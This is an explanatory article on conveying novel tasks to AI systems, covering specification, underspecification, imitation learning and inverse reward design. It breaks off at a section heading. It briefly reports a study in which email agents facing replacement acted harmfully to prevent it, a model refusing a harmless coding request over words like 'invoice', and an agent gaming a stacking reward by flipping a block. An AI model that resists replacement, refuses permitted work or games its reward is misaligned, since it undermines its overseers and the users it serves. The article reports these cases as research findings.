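# Asking an AI system to do something nobody has shown it

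## What makes a task new to an AI system

Developers build most present-day AI systems by machine learning. They let a learning algorithm adjust the system until it does well on a large set of examples, rather than writing out each step of a program themselves. People then give the system work that the examples did not cover. Researchers have long studied how well such systems perform outside their examples, under the name of generalization. Most of that research concerns ability, such as whether an image classifier still labels a cat correctly in a photograph from a different camera. A smaller body of work, much of it in AI safety, examines whether a person can convey to a system what they want done when nobody has shown it the task.

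A woman whose father has just died asks an AI assistant to close his email account. She tells it to keep anything the family would want, cancel anything that costs money, and write to nobody who has not yet heard the news. Probably no developer has ever recorded an example of this job. But its parts are ordinary, and an assistant that can search a mailbox, spot a subscription and draft a letter is able to do it, in the sense that some sequence of actions available to it would satisfy her. Her request may not be enough to identify that sequence, however. The chess club's newsletter costs money, but the family might want it. An automatic "this account is closing" reply to a cousin who has not heard the news may or may not count as writing to them. A more skilled assistant would avoid botching a cancellation, but it could still cancel a newsletter the family wanted. Writers on AI safety described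 an early version of this difficulty in the 2010s, calling it the task identification problem.

### How a person conveys a task

The task is what the person wants done, including the limits on how it may be done. A specification is anything that conveys the task to the system. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, distinguish three kinds of specification. The "ideal specification" is the task, for example that a robot should move a mug from one place to another within a certain time, without breaking the mug or anything else. The "design specification" is what the designer builds in, such as a formula that rewards keeping a distance from other objects and deducts points for slowness or for a misplaced mug. The "revealed specification" is what the robot does in operation. Problems can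 arise when the design specification differs from the ideal one, or when the revealed specification differs from the design specification.

A model is a large set of adjustable numbers, and during training a learning algorithm changes them little by little to improve a score. When the system has to act, the result is a policy, the rule it uses to pick its next action, which is usually a trained network. The score can come from a reward function, which is a formula that rates states or actions. It can also come from demonstrations, which are recorded examples of someone doing the task, and the policy then scores well by matching them. A third option is for people to judge results, while a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which results they would prefer and replaces the formula. After training, users of a language model can also write an instruction, add a few examples, and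 answer any questions the system asks.

Rudner and Toner point out that demonstrations can convey only what people are able to demonstrate. Models also don't treat these routes as interchangeable when a user combines them. *When Specifications Conflict* (2026) reports tests of language models on 550 mathematical problems in which two descriptions of the same function disagreed. The models tended to follow formal notation, or formal notation put into words, over plain English and input–output examples. A user who writes a loose sentence and a formula that contradicts it has therefore probably conveyed the formula, even if they meant the sentence.

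### Four degrees of novelty

A request is in-distribution when it is of the same kind as the cases in training and comes up about as often. Requests can differ from those cases by a little or a lot. Suppose a developer has trained an office assistant to sort invoices and draft letters.

| Degree of novelty | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New instance | The particulars | This month's invoices from a regular supplier |
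| New wording | The phrase | "Put the bills in order", where training always had "sort the invoices" |
| New combination | The joining of familiar parts | Sort the invoices, then draft a letter about each overdue one |
| New task | The job itself | Close the dead father's email account |

Only the last row is a novel task, meaning one that was in neither the training data nor the designer's plans. The distinction between it and the row above is not sharp, since closing an account can also be described as a series of searches, cancellations and letters. But the assistant does the combined invoice job well if it sorts and writes well, and its training covered both. Closing an account also requires judging what a grieving family would want to keep, which training on sorting and letters doesn't teach.

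François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) explains why the designer's plans matter. It distinguishes two kinds of generalization. "System-centric" generalization is the ability to handle situations that the system itself has not met. "Developer-aware" generalization is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met. The second definition is stricter because a developer who foresees a situation can write the answer into the program, and the program's success then reflects the developer's foresight. Chollet's example is ANALOGY, a 1960s program that solved geometric puzzles from human intelligence tests. Its programmer had studied the puzzles and worked out how to solve them in the abstract, so he had done the part that the tests were supposed to measure.

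Chollet also ranked generalization by how far it extends. Local generalization covers new cases from a known source, such as unseen photographs for a classifier of cats and dogs. Broad generalization covers a whole family of related tasks, including situations the system's makers could not have foreseen. His example is a robot that can enter a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Extreme generalization covers tasks that share only abstract features with anything earlier. In 2019 he thought no AI system had reached the extreme level, but the definitions do not depend on that view. They describe only ability, so a robot could pass the coffee test even if it used milk that the householder was saving for the baby.

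Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, state novelty in terms of probability. Their subject is in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a job from an instruction and a few examples in the prompt, with no change to its trained numbers. They picture the model's original training as a mixture of tasks. Each task *t* has a prior probability π(*t*), roughly its share of the mixture, and each instruction *i* has a probability *p*(*i* | *t*) of going with that task. Given a prompt with *N* examples, an ideal reasoner would weigh every task by a product (leaving out a factor for the final query):

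weight of *t* = π(*t*) × *p*(*i* | *t*) × *p*(example 1 | *t*) × … × *p*(example *N* | *t*)

An instruction is unsupported for a task when *p*(*i* | *t*) = 0, which means that training never paired those words with that task, though the words themselves may be common. For example, an Indian English speaker who writes "please revert with the numbers" wants a reply, but in the coding data a model was trained on, "revert" mostly meant undoing a change. A task is outside training altogether when π(*t*) = 0. Its weight is then zero no matter how many examples the prompt contains, because π(*t*) is one of the factors multiplied to get that weight. Tong and colleagues say a model might still carry out such a task as a chain of familiar ones. They also prove theorems and run experiments on when examples can make up for an unsupported instruction.

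In theory, a pairing is unsupported only if its probability is exactly zero. In practice, Tong and colleagues also treat a very rare pairing as unsupported, since a model may never have learned it reliably. They concede that nobody can observe the exact support of a real language model, so calling a task new to a particular model is nearly always an informed guess.

### Ten thousand invoices that settle nothing

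Direction can also fail when no probability is zero and the system has encountered every candidate task many times. Suppose a system learns from thousands of invoices that a clerk has sorted. The supplier numbers its invoices in sequence on the day it issues them, so sorting by date and by invoice number always gives the same order. The system therefore can't tell from the sorted piles which of the two rules the clerk meant to convey.

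Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an exact answer:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express how strongly the system favours one rule before it gets any examples. If its earlier training makes "by date" three times as probable as "by number", the prior odds are 3 to 1. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the examples if the clerk sorts by date, divided by their probability if the clerk sorts by number. Each pile is equally probable under both rules, so it contributes a ratio of 1. Multiplying the prior odds by 1 for each pile leaves them at 3 to 1 even after ten thousand piles, a probability of 75 per cent for "by date".

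Now the supplier reissues an old invoice with its old number and a new date. If the clerk never makes mistakes, where the clerk files it rules out one of the two candidate rules. If the clerk files one such sheet in a hundred by the wrong rule, its position gives a likelihood ratio of 99 to 1 in favour of the rule it matches. If the clerk files it by number, odds of 3 to 1 for "by date" become 33 to 1 for "by number", a probability of about 97 per cent. This one example helps distinguish the rules, which ten thousand uninformative examples could not do. An instruction such as "by date, please" would also distinguish them.

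People choose an example or phrase that separates two rules only once they have noticed that there are two, and a clerk whose invoices all fit both rules has no reason to notice. Tong and colleagues give a similar case. A prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris fits both "name the capital" and "name the largest city", but for the United States the two rules give different answers, Washington and New York. Pairing Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul rules out "name the capital". The theorems showing that enough examples eventually identify the task assume that any two tasks produce statistically different examples, but the clerk's invoices look the same under either rule.

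Ordinary testing does not distinguish the two rules either. Developers usually hold back part of their data and check the trained system against it, but the held-back invoices come from the same supplier, and both rules score 100 per cent on them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-back data from the same source. They trained networks that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes the starting values. The networks performed similarly on the usual tests but differently on tests built to probe how they would behave in use. This pattern appeared in every application they tried, across image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records.

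There are also far more than two possible rules. The clerk might be sorting by postmark, by due date, or by number for this supplier and by date for everyone else. According to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), there are many more ways to do well on training data than the one the programmers had in mind, and a training environment may not hold enough information to tell the intended objective from others. This is an old problem in philosophy. Henderson's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Problem of Induction*, describes the difficulty of justifying any step from what people have observed to what they have not, such as expecting the next loaf of bread to nourish us because bread has done so until now.

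### What decides when the examples do not

With a likelihood ratio of 1, the prior odds alone determine the posterior odds. This isn't a problem in itself, because people can teach one another from a handful of examples when they share most of their leanings, and a system that shares its user's leanings needs very little instruction.

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested how GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, interprets examples that fit more than one task. In one test, the prompt contained sixteen short labelled reviews. Every review labelled 1 was a positive review of a film and every review labelled 0 was a negative review of a restaurant, so the label could stand for sentiment or for subject. The researchers then gave the model reviews on which the two readings disagree, such as praise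 for a restaurant, and counted how often its answers followed each reading. It strongly favoured sentiment, as most people would. On harder tasks with pairs of sentences, it often relied on surface features such as shared words, while a version that OpenAI had further trained to follow instructions leaned towards the usual reading.

The same experiments show that real models differ from the ideal reasoner in the invoice example. When the researchers wanted the less usual reading, the instruction-trained model gave it about 31 per cent of the time on average. Adding examples that fitted only that reading raised the figure to about 52 per cent. Those examples should have settled the question, but they left the model with roughly no preference, which would be 50 per cent. The model dates from early 2023, so the figures should not be assumed to hold for current ones. But the result does show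 that a trained network need not follow Bayes's rule, under which one example can settle the question.

Developers can also set the leaning on purpose. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment similar to the invoice example. They trained two copies of a small open model, Llama 3.1-8B, on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences. The first copy's documents attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the second's to a liking for American things. Both copies were then trained on the same conversations expressing the preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. When asked about art, transport and fashion, the first copy preferred cheaper items. The second took more pro-American positions on political and cultural questions. Since both copies were trained on the same conversations, the difference must have come from the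 earlier documents.

Li and colleagues also tested the method in a higher-stakes setting. They trained models on simple conversations, then tested them as company email agents that discover they may be replaced and have a chance to do harm to prevent it. Training on the explanatory documents first cut the rate of harmful behaviour from 68 to 5 per cent in one model and from 54 to 7 per cent in another. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to this reduction. With enough data, conversations that included written-out reasoning matched the result in one of the models, so the documents may matter most when examples are scarce or, as with a novel task, absent.

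A leaning can also go wrong without anyone intending it. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that further training on narrow, factually defensible material of a kind that passes content moderation shifted models' answers on many topics the material didn't cover, sometimes to extremes. A company that trains a model on its own documents could cause such a shift by accident.

### Three claims of different strength

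Discussions of this subject tend to shift between three claims. The first is that examples alone don't guarantee that a system will do what the person meant in a new case. The second is that systems often get it wrong in practice. The third and strongest is that present methods cannot direct highly capable systems on new tasks at all.

The no-guarantee claim follows from the invoice argument, so no experiment will overturn it. It applies only to examples that fit more than one candidate rule. Instructions or questions could still settle which rule is intended, and a system with good leanings could still guess right every time.

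*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the better recent evidence on whether systems often fail. Post-training is the stage in which developers turn a raw language model into an assistant, using many separate data sets that each teach one behaviour. These data sets contain examples of the behaviour but few examples of where it should stop, so models pick up accidental cues for it. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless programming request, apparently because it contained words like "invoice" and "voucher". The researchers built an automated search to find such cases. One model writes prompts with chosen features, the target model answers, and a judge model scores how inappropriate the answer is. The search then favours the features that appeared in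 the worst cases. All the model families they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, had such failures.

The search returned unwarranted refusals in 100 per cent of its final outputs for several models, and in 1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures show what a deliberate search can find, and give little indication of how often an ordinary user would encounter such refusals. Most of the prompts still produced the failures at rates of tens of per cent after rewording, so they were not flukes. But arithmetic and routine programming are about as familiar as tasks get. If accidental cues can misdirect a model on these, one would expect worse on a novel task, though that would need separate evidence.

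A more capable AI system need not have human-like leanings, according to an argument in *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on the risks of advanced AI. A person knows from life that wild cats are cats. A classifier trained only on pictures of house cats and dogs may have no way to infer this, and it would not learn it by becoming superhumanly accurate on pictures of that sort.

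This argument works well for classifiers that learn from one narrow set of pictures. It is weaker for language models, which train on an enormous record of what people say and want, and can ask the user when a request is unclear. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) reports that they can often clarify an ambiguous task by asking. Rudner and Toner found in 2021 that no available method guaranteed that systems would do what their designers want, but this is a much weaker claim than that systems cannot do it.

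Evidence for the boldest claim would have to come from cases where the system is capable of the task, people have tried the best available ways of conveying it, and the system still does something other than what they wanted. Failures due to lack of skill would not count. Such cases are hard to find because nobody can search a large model's training data thoroughly enough to certify that a task was absent from it, and when the task is also new to the user, the user may be unable to tell whether the system did the right task.

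## Learning to drive from a human driver: what demonstrations leave out

People who cannot write down what good driving consists of can still drive while a machine records them. ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was an early system that learned this way. It was a small neural network that steered the Navlab, a Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University fitted with a camera and computers.

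*ALVINN*, Dean Pomerleau's 1989 paper, reports that he trained the first version of his system on 1,200 artificial pictures of roads, each paired with the correct steering direction, rather than on a human's driving. The van then followed a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. Pomerleau already planned to train on human driving, and he warned that the network would need examples of returning to the middle of the road after a mistake as well as examples of accurate driving.

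Pomerleau carried out the plan soon afterwards and described it in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. While a person drove at about four miles per hour, the software trained a network to match each camera image, reduced to 30 by 32 pixels, to the driver's steering direction at that moment. After about five minutes, the network could steer the van along that road, and along stretches not included in its training, at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

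### A driver who never strays

Recordings of ordinary driving alone would not have produced this result. A competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, so every recorded image shows the road from the middle. When a network steers, it will sometimes drift, and its camera then shows a view that none of the recordings contain.

Pomerleau made the missing examples in software. He shifted and rotated each image to create 14 more, in which the van appeared to be up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointing up to six degrees off course. For each new image, he computed the steering direction that would bring the van from there to the point the driver had been heading for. The original and its 14 variants then replaced 15 older images in a training set of 200. This also stopped a long straight stretch from filling the set with near-identical images, which would have made the network forget how to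 take curves.

The first version's simulated roads could also have supplied off-centre views, but they left out other situations. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau recalls that a network trained on gently curving artificial roads performed poorly at a sharp bend on a real road.

The shifted images worked because Pomerleau knew what a driver would do from those positions. The recordings did not contain that knowledge, so the van's ability to recover came partly from his foresight. He later did the same for traffic. According to Pomerleau (1992), in *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving*, a typical four-minute training run included few or no passing cars, and the network could drive erratically when one appeared. He modelled how such rare events look and added them to the training images, though he could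 add only the situations he had thought of. A network trained on two miles of highway then drove 21.2 miles at up to 55 miles per hour.

One failure surprised Pomerleau. He had trained ALVINN on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side. It drove well in that direction, but on the way back, with the ditch on its left, it swerved from side to side. When Pomerleau examined the network's hidden units, he found only weak detectors for the road and a heavy reliance on the ditch. "Stay on the road" and "keep the ditch at this distance on the right" had required the same steering throughout the recordings, much as date and invoice number gave the same order in the clerk's piles. Shifting the images could not separate the two rules, because the ditch moves with the road.

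### How small errors grow

The general method is called behaviour cloning. While an expert does the task, a recorder stores each state (what the system can observe at that moment) and the action the expert took. A learning algorithm then adjusts a policy until it predicts the expert's action from the state, just as a classifier predicts a label from a photograph. Once trained, the policy takes control.

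In the last step, the policy's own actions help determine which states it meets next. A classifier that mislabels one photograph gets the next photograph regardless, but a van that steers badly gets a worse view of the road. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. Let *e* be the policy's error rate on the states that the expert visits, *T* the number of steps in the task, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Then:

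cost of the clone ≤ cost of the expert + *T*² × *e*

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square informally, using a policy that errs with probability *e* at each step and is completely lost after its first error. The first error comes at step *t* with probability *e*(1 − *e*)^(*t* − 1), and it ruins the remaining *T* − *t* + 1 steps.

With an error rate of one in a hundred, a policy on a hundred-step task would lose one step on average if each error affected only the step where it occurred. It would lose about 37 if it never recovered from its first error. The general bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100, or every step of the task, because *e* is an average over the whole run. A policy that always errs at the first step, and would make no other error on the expert's route, also has an error rate of 0.01, and it can lose all hundred steps.

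The bound is uninformative at these values because the cost could not exceed 100 anyway. It guarantees an extra cost of at most one step only if the error rate is one in ten thousand or lower.

### Labelling the states the learner reaches

Pomerleau had guessed where the van might stray. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed letting the learner stray and then asking the expert what to do. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), first trains a policy to imitate the expert's demonstrations. It then runs that policy, and the expert labels each state the policy reaches with the action they would take there. The algorithm adds these labeled states to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats.

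The extra cost is then at most *u* × *T* × *e*, plus a constant. Here *u* is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the task if the expert takes over immediately.

| Method | Bound on extra cost | With *e* = 0.01 and *T* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | *T*²*e* | 100 |
| DAgger, an error costs one step (*u* = 1) | *uTe* | 1, plus the constant |
| DAgger, recovery takes five steps (*u* = 5) | *uTe* | 5, plus the constant |
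| DAgger, no recovery possible (*u* = 100) | *uTe* | 100, plus the constant |

If the van has gone over a cliff, the expert's advice is no help, and the last row gives no improvement on cloning.

The two bounds also define *e* differently. For cloning, it is the error rate on the states the expert visits, while for DAgger it is the error rate of the best single policy on the states that the successive learners visit, over all the rounds. The learners' states may be harder, so a clone with an error rate of 0.01 in the middle of the road may have a much higher one at the edge. The main theorem also assumes unlimited recordings in each round, a number of rounds that grows roughly with *u* × *T*, and a "no-regret" learning algorithm, meaning one whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Ross and colleagues prove another version for limited recordings, which needs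 more rounds. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, stresses that the guarantee is limited by the error a policy can achieve on the visited states.

Ross and colleagues tested the method on a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. A person supplied the steering. Extra laps of expert driving did not improve the clone, because the laps were nearly all alike and none contained a recovery. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with about a thousand labels each, the kart no longer fell off. In a second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, the clone often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so the clone had no example of what to do once it was touching one.

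These gains could have come from having more labels. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) controlled for this by comparing two ways of collecting the same number of labelled states, 26,373, to train a policy to pull objects out of clutter. The policy succeeded in 66.7 per cent of trials when the teacher was in control during the recordings, and in 87.8 per cent when the teacher labelled states that the learner had reached. With about four times as many labels, the figures were 78.8 and 90.7 per cent. More expert recordings helped here, unlike in the kart game, but did not close the gap.

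Later theory complicates the picture given by the two bounds. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that in the worst case no method of querying the expert can beat cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that cloning's shortfall relative to the expert can also grow only in proportion to *T*. Their result requires an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, a policy class that includes the expert's policy and whose policies each apply one rule at every step, and training with the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises giving a low probability to the expert's actions. In their simulated walking task and Atari game, longer runs did not make the clone worse. They still expect querying the expert to help in practice, for reasons that current theory captures poorly.

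The problem is worse for continuous movements such as those of a robot arm, where errors can grow exponentially with *T*. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that two common practices prevent this without repeated rounds of questions. If the machine settles by itself after a disturbance, the policy can commit to short sequences of actions instead of reacting at every instant. Otherwise, the demonstrators can add small random disturbances to the expert's movements so that the recordings include corrections. Pomerleau got such corrections by shifting images instead of physically disturbing the movements.

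All of these methods need an expert who can recover. Zhang and colleagues assume one, and DAgger needs an expert who knows the right action in states a competent person would never reach. For *Mario*, the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. People find the job harder. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that when control keeps switching between the policy and the expert, the system oscillates and experts struggle to give useful corrections. Some variants therefore let the person decide when to take over, and others request help only in unfamiliar or risky states, but none of these methods helps with a task that nobody knows how to do.

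### Working back from the behaviour to the aim

A reward function that captures what the driver was trying to achieve might help a system plan a route through an unfamiliar town, where a policy that copies steering is of little use. Inverse reinforcement learning takes recorded behaviour and a model of the environment, and searches for a reward function that would make the behaviour a good choice. The system can then use that function to plan in places where nobody has given a demonstration. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that researchers often prefer this method to copying when a system has to move to new environments or outperform its teacher.

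Suppose a woman drives home every evening by a 4-kilometre river road with no traffic lights. She never takes the other route, the high street, which is 6 kilometres long and has five sets of lights. In a new town, the choice is between a 3-kilometre road with six sets of lights and a 5-kilometre road with none.

| Candidate reward function | Home town: river road / high street | New town: road with lights / clear road | Choice in the new town |
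|---|---|---|---|
| −1 per kilometre | −4 / −6 | −3 / −5 | Road with lights |
| −1 per set of lights | 0 / −5 | −6 / 0 | Clear road |
| −1 per kilometre and per set of lights | −4 / −11 | −9 / −5 | Clear road |
| 0 for everything | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Either |

All four functions are consistent with her behaviour at home, even the last, which rates every route equally. The first three all predict the same choice, so by the odds argument in the previous section, watching her take the river road on another thousand evenings would not help tell them apart.

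Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward leaves the best route unchanged. We can resolve the rest, at least in principle, by watching her choose in enough different environments. One evening in the new town would show whether distance alone matters to her. But this method assumes she always takes the route that is best by her own standards.

### Aims and mistakes

If a driver misses a turning and adds ten minutes to her journey, an algorithm that treats her behaviour as optimal has to infer that she wanted the detour. To avoid this mistake, it must infer how she makes decisions as well as what she wants.

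Armstrong and Mindermann call the driver's decision process a planner, which takes in a reward function and produces a policy. The planner includes all her biases, forgetfulness and skill. The observer sees only the policy and has to work out both the planner and the reward, which is like being told that two numbers add up to ten and having to name both. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward into that behaviour.

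Even if the algorithm can already predict what the driver would do in every state of the environment, several absurd explanations fit her behavior perfectly. She may be fully rational, with a reward function that gives 1 for each action she takes and 0 for any other. She may want nothing and act as she does regardless. Or she may be perfectly anti-rational, with the opposite reward function, and always choose the actions that score worst on it. A system meant to help her should act very differently depending on which explanation is true. Without assumptions about how she turns her goals into actions, any policy the system adopts will have a shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible under some reward function that fits her behavior.

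The paper's main argument is that choosing the simplest explanation fails. It measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits her behaviour must be able to regenerate it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The absurd pairs come close to this minimum because they can be built from the behaviour in a few short operations. A sensible account is longer because it must also specify which parts of her behaviour are preferences and which are errors. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward in any sensible account gives another account that is almost as short but attributes the opposite aims to her.

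One objection is that program length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that the sensible account would be the shortest in a suitably chosen language, and they claim their result only for "reasonable" languages, which nobody has defined exactly. But an observer who picks a language because it favours sensible accounts has already judged which accounts are sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann call such judgements normative assumptions and argue that observation alone cannot supply them.

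A more practical response is to accept that assumptions are necessary and look for modest ones. A common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value to them. This works for a single missed turning but works badly for a systematic mistake, because a driver who misses the same turning every evening looks like someone who enjoys the detour. Other researchers have modelled particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred them together with the preferences. Another proposal is to treat apparent mistakes as a sensible use of limited thinking time, though Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely difficult to do.

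People usually agree about who has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share normative assumptions, which a designer could try to build into a system. The driver could also explain that she missed the turning. Strictly, her explanation is one more piece of behaviour, and it helps only an observer who assumes that she is honest and knows her own mind, but most people would readily assume that. The theorem rules out learning a person's aims with no assumptions about people, but a few ordinary assumptions may help a great deal.

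### Correcting the learner one task at a time

A designer might not need to identify the reward function in advance if someone corrects the system as it works. Amin, Jiang and Singh studied this arrangement in 2017 and called it repeated inverse reinforcement learning. The learner faces a series of new tasks on a person's behalf. When it acts in a way the person would not have chosen, the person demonstrates the right behaviour, and the learner moves on to the next task.

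A simplified version shows why the number of mistakes can have a limit. The learner starts with 1,000 candidate reward functions, one of which is the driver's, and each candidate has one best route in each town. In every new town, the learner takes the route that is best under the most remaining candidates. If this is wrong, the driver shows the right route, and the learner discards every candidate with a different best route. The right route was best under no more candidates than the one the learner took, so at most half of the candidates remain. Halving 1,000 candidates nine times leaves only the driver's, so the learner makes at most nine mistakes, however many towns it visits. In general, the limit is the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidates.

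If the reward is a weighted sum of features such as distance and lights, there are infinitely many candidate rewards. A similar elimination argument still works if we ignore mistakes smaller than a set tolerance. The limit on the number of larger mistakes then depends on the number of features and the tolerance, and it does not grow with the number of tasks.

This guarantee is more useful for new tasks than anything cloning provides, but its assumptions are demanding. The true reward function must be among the candidates and must stay the same from task to task. The person has to notice every mistake and demonstrate the right behaviour without error, which sets aside the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raise. The guarantee also limits only the number of mistakes, not their severity, so one of the nine could be a crash. The learner also cannot tell when it has made its last mistake, because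 a long run of successes may mean only that the towns were similar.

### Robots and new instructions in 2026

Today's robots learn from far more demonstrations than ALVINN did, and users direct them in words. *GigaBrain-0.7* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on over 37,000 hours of recorded activity from 16 types of robot body and about 270 million samples of images and text. One part of the system breaks a long instruction into subtasks, a second produces the movements, and a third predicts what the scene should look like next and how far the job has progressed. Splitting up an instruction is a plausible way to handle a new combination of familiar skills. The developers report substantial gains over earlier models in following instructions and in attempting tasks without task-specific training. These are their own results, and a gain over earlier models does not show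 how often a robot completes a combination it has never practised. They also write that training on demonstrations is still limited by which situations the recordings cover and how well the robot acts in them. To go further, they use human corrections of the robot's own attempts, as DAgger did.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-3D Policy*, tested a narrower kind of novelty. Their robots learned families of tasks, such as reaching for a point, pushing an object or opening a door, from demonstrations that covered only some of the possible positions and distances. They then tested the robots on other positions and distances without further training. These are new instances of familiar tasks on the scale of the previous section. The usual training method compresses the whole instruction into one summary and the whole movement into another, then matches the two, so instructions that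 differ only in a distance can look almost the same. The new method also matches individual words with moments of the movement.

In simulation, this raised the average success rate by 11.0 to 14.2 percentage points on three benchmarks, with gains in all 15 task families. On a real robot arm, with 20 test instructions per task, average success rose from 47.5 to 65.0 per cent. These figures also come from the developers. About a third of the real-world attempts still failed, and the averages do not show whether the robot misread the instruction or carried out the movement badly.

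A preliminary experiment by Yang and colleagues comes closer to separating the two. In a simulated reaching task, the robot could learn the target's position from the scene, from the instruction, or from both. It succeeded in 54.7 per cent of trials when both gave the position, 55.0 per cent when only the scene did, and 12.7 per cent when only the instruction did. The words made almost no difference when the scene already showed the position. The arm and the movement were the same in each case, so most of the drop with the instruction alone reflects a failure to convey the target's position in words.

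## Lavaland: a written reward meets terrain its author never considered

A designer who knows what good behaviour is can write the reward function herself, so the system does not have to infer it from recordings. But she will test it only in the situations she has in mind, and it may reward the wrong thing in others. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out in *Specification gaming* that the false assumptions behind a specification are often details the designer never considered. They ask whether a system could correct for such assumptions instead of exploiting them.

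*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) had already proposed a way to do this. Its example is Alice, an engineer whose robot should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. She expects only lawns and dirt paths, and her reward function works well on both. Then the robot comes to a field with lava in it. If the reward function has a separate number for lava, Alice had no reason to choose it carefully. If the robot can only sort terrain into the kinds she planned for, it will assign lava more or less arbitrarily to one of them. Either way, a robot that maximises the written reward may drive straight through the lava.

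### What Alice's reward is evidence of

A robot normally treats its reward function as the definition of the task. In inverse reward design, the robot treats it as evidence about what Alice wanted, much as inverse reinforcement learning treats a driver's behaviour. The central assumption is that Alice probably wrote a reward that leads to good behaviour, by her own standards, in the terrain she was designing for. Bayes's rule then gives:

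probability of an aim, given the written reward ∝ prior probability of the aim × probability that a designer with that aim would have written this reward

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". In symbols:

P(*w*\* | *w̃*, *M*) ∝ P(*w*\*) × exp(*β* × *w*\*·*φ*) / *Z*(*w*\*)

*w̃* is the set of weights Alice wrote for features such as dirt and grass, *w*\* is a candidate for the weights she intends, and *M* is the training terrain. The robot works out how it would behave in *M* under the written reward and counts the features along the way, which gives *φ*. The product *w*\*·*φ* scores that behaviour by the candidate weights. The term *Z*(*w*\*) sums the same exponential over all the rewards Alice could have written, so that their probabilities add up to one. The number *β* measures how good a designer Alice is. If it is zero, she writes rewards at random and the robot learns nothing from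 them.

Suppose Alice can write one of two rewards. The first penalises grass and sends the robot along a six-step dirt path, and the second ignores grass and sends it on a four-step shortcut across the lawn. Each step costs 1 point, and *β* is 1. If Alice dislikes grass by 1 point per step, the dirt path is worth −6 to her and the shortcut −8, so she writes the first reward with probability e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸), or about 0.88. If she doesn't mind grass, the shortcut is worth −4, and the probability that she writes the first reward falls to about 0.12. When the robot receives the first reward, the odds that she dislikes grass rise by a factor of about 7.4.

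Lava is different because neither path touches it. Its weight is multiplied by zero lava cells, so the lava term in the exponential is zero whether the weight is −10, 0 or +10. The term is also zero throughout *Z*, because this terrain has no lava for any reward Alice could have written to lead the robot onto. The likelihood ratio between any two lava weights is therefore 1, as it was for the clerk's invoices, and the robot's probabilities for the lava weight don't change. Even if Alice's reward explicitly gives lava a weight of zero, that is no evidence that she is indifferent to it.

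Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people interpret each other's words. A listener who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that some are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. Alice hadn't considered lava, so the robot should not conclude anything from her silence about it.

This works only if the robot knows which terrain Alice designed the reward for. If it wrongly assumed that her training terrain contained lava, it would treat the zero for lava as deliberate. The reward must also have produced roughly the behavior she wanted on that terrain. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent flipped the block over instead. If the designer had deployed this reward without watching the result, inverse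 reward design would have treated it as evidence that she wanted the block flipped.

### Average and worst case

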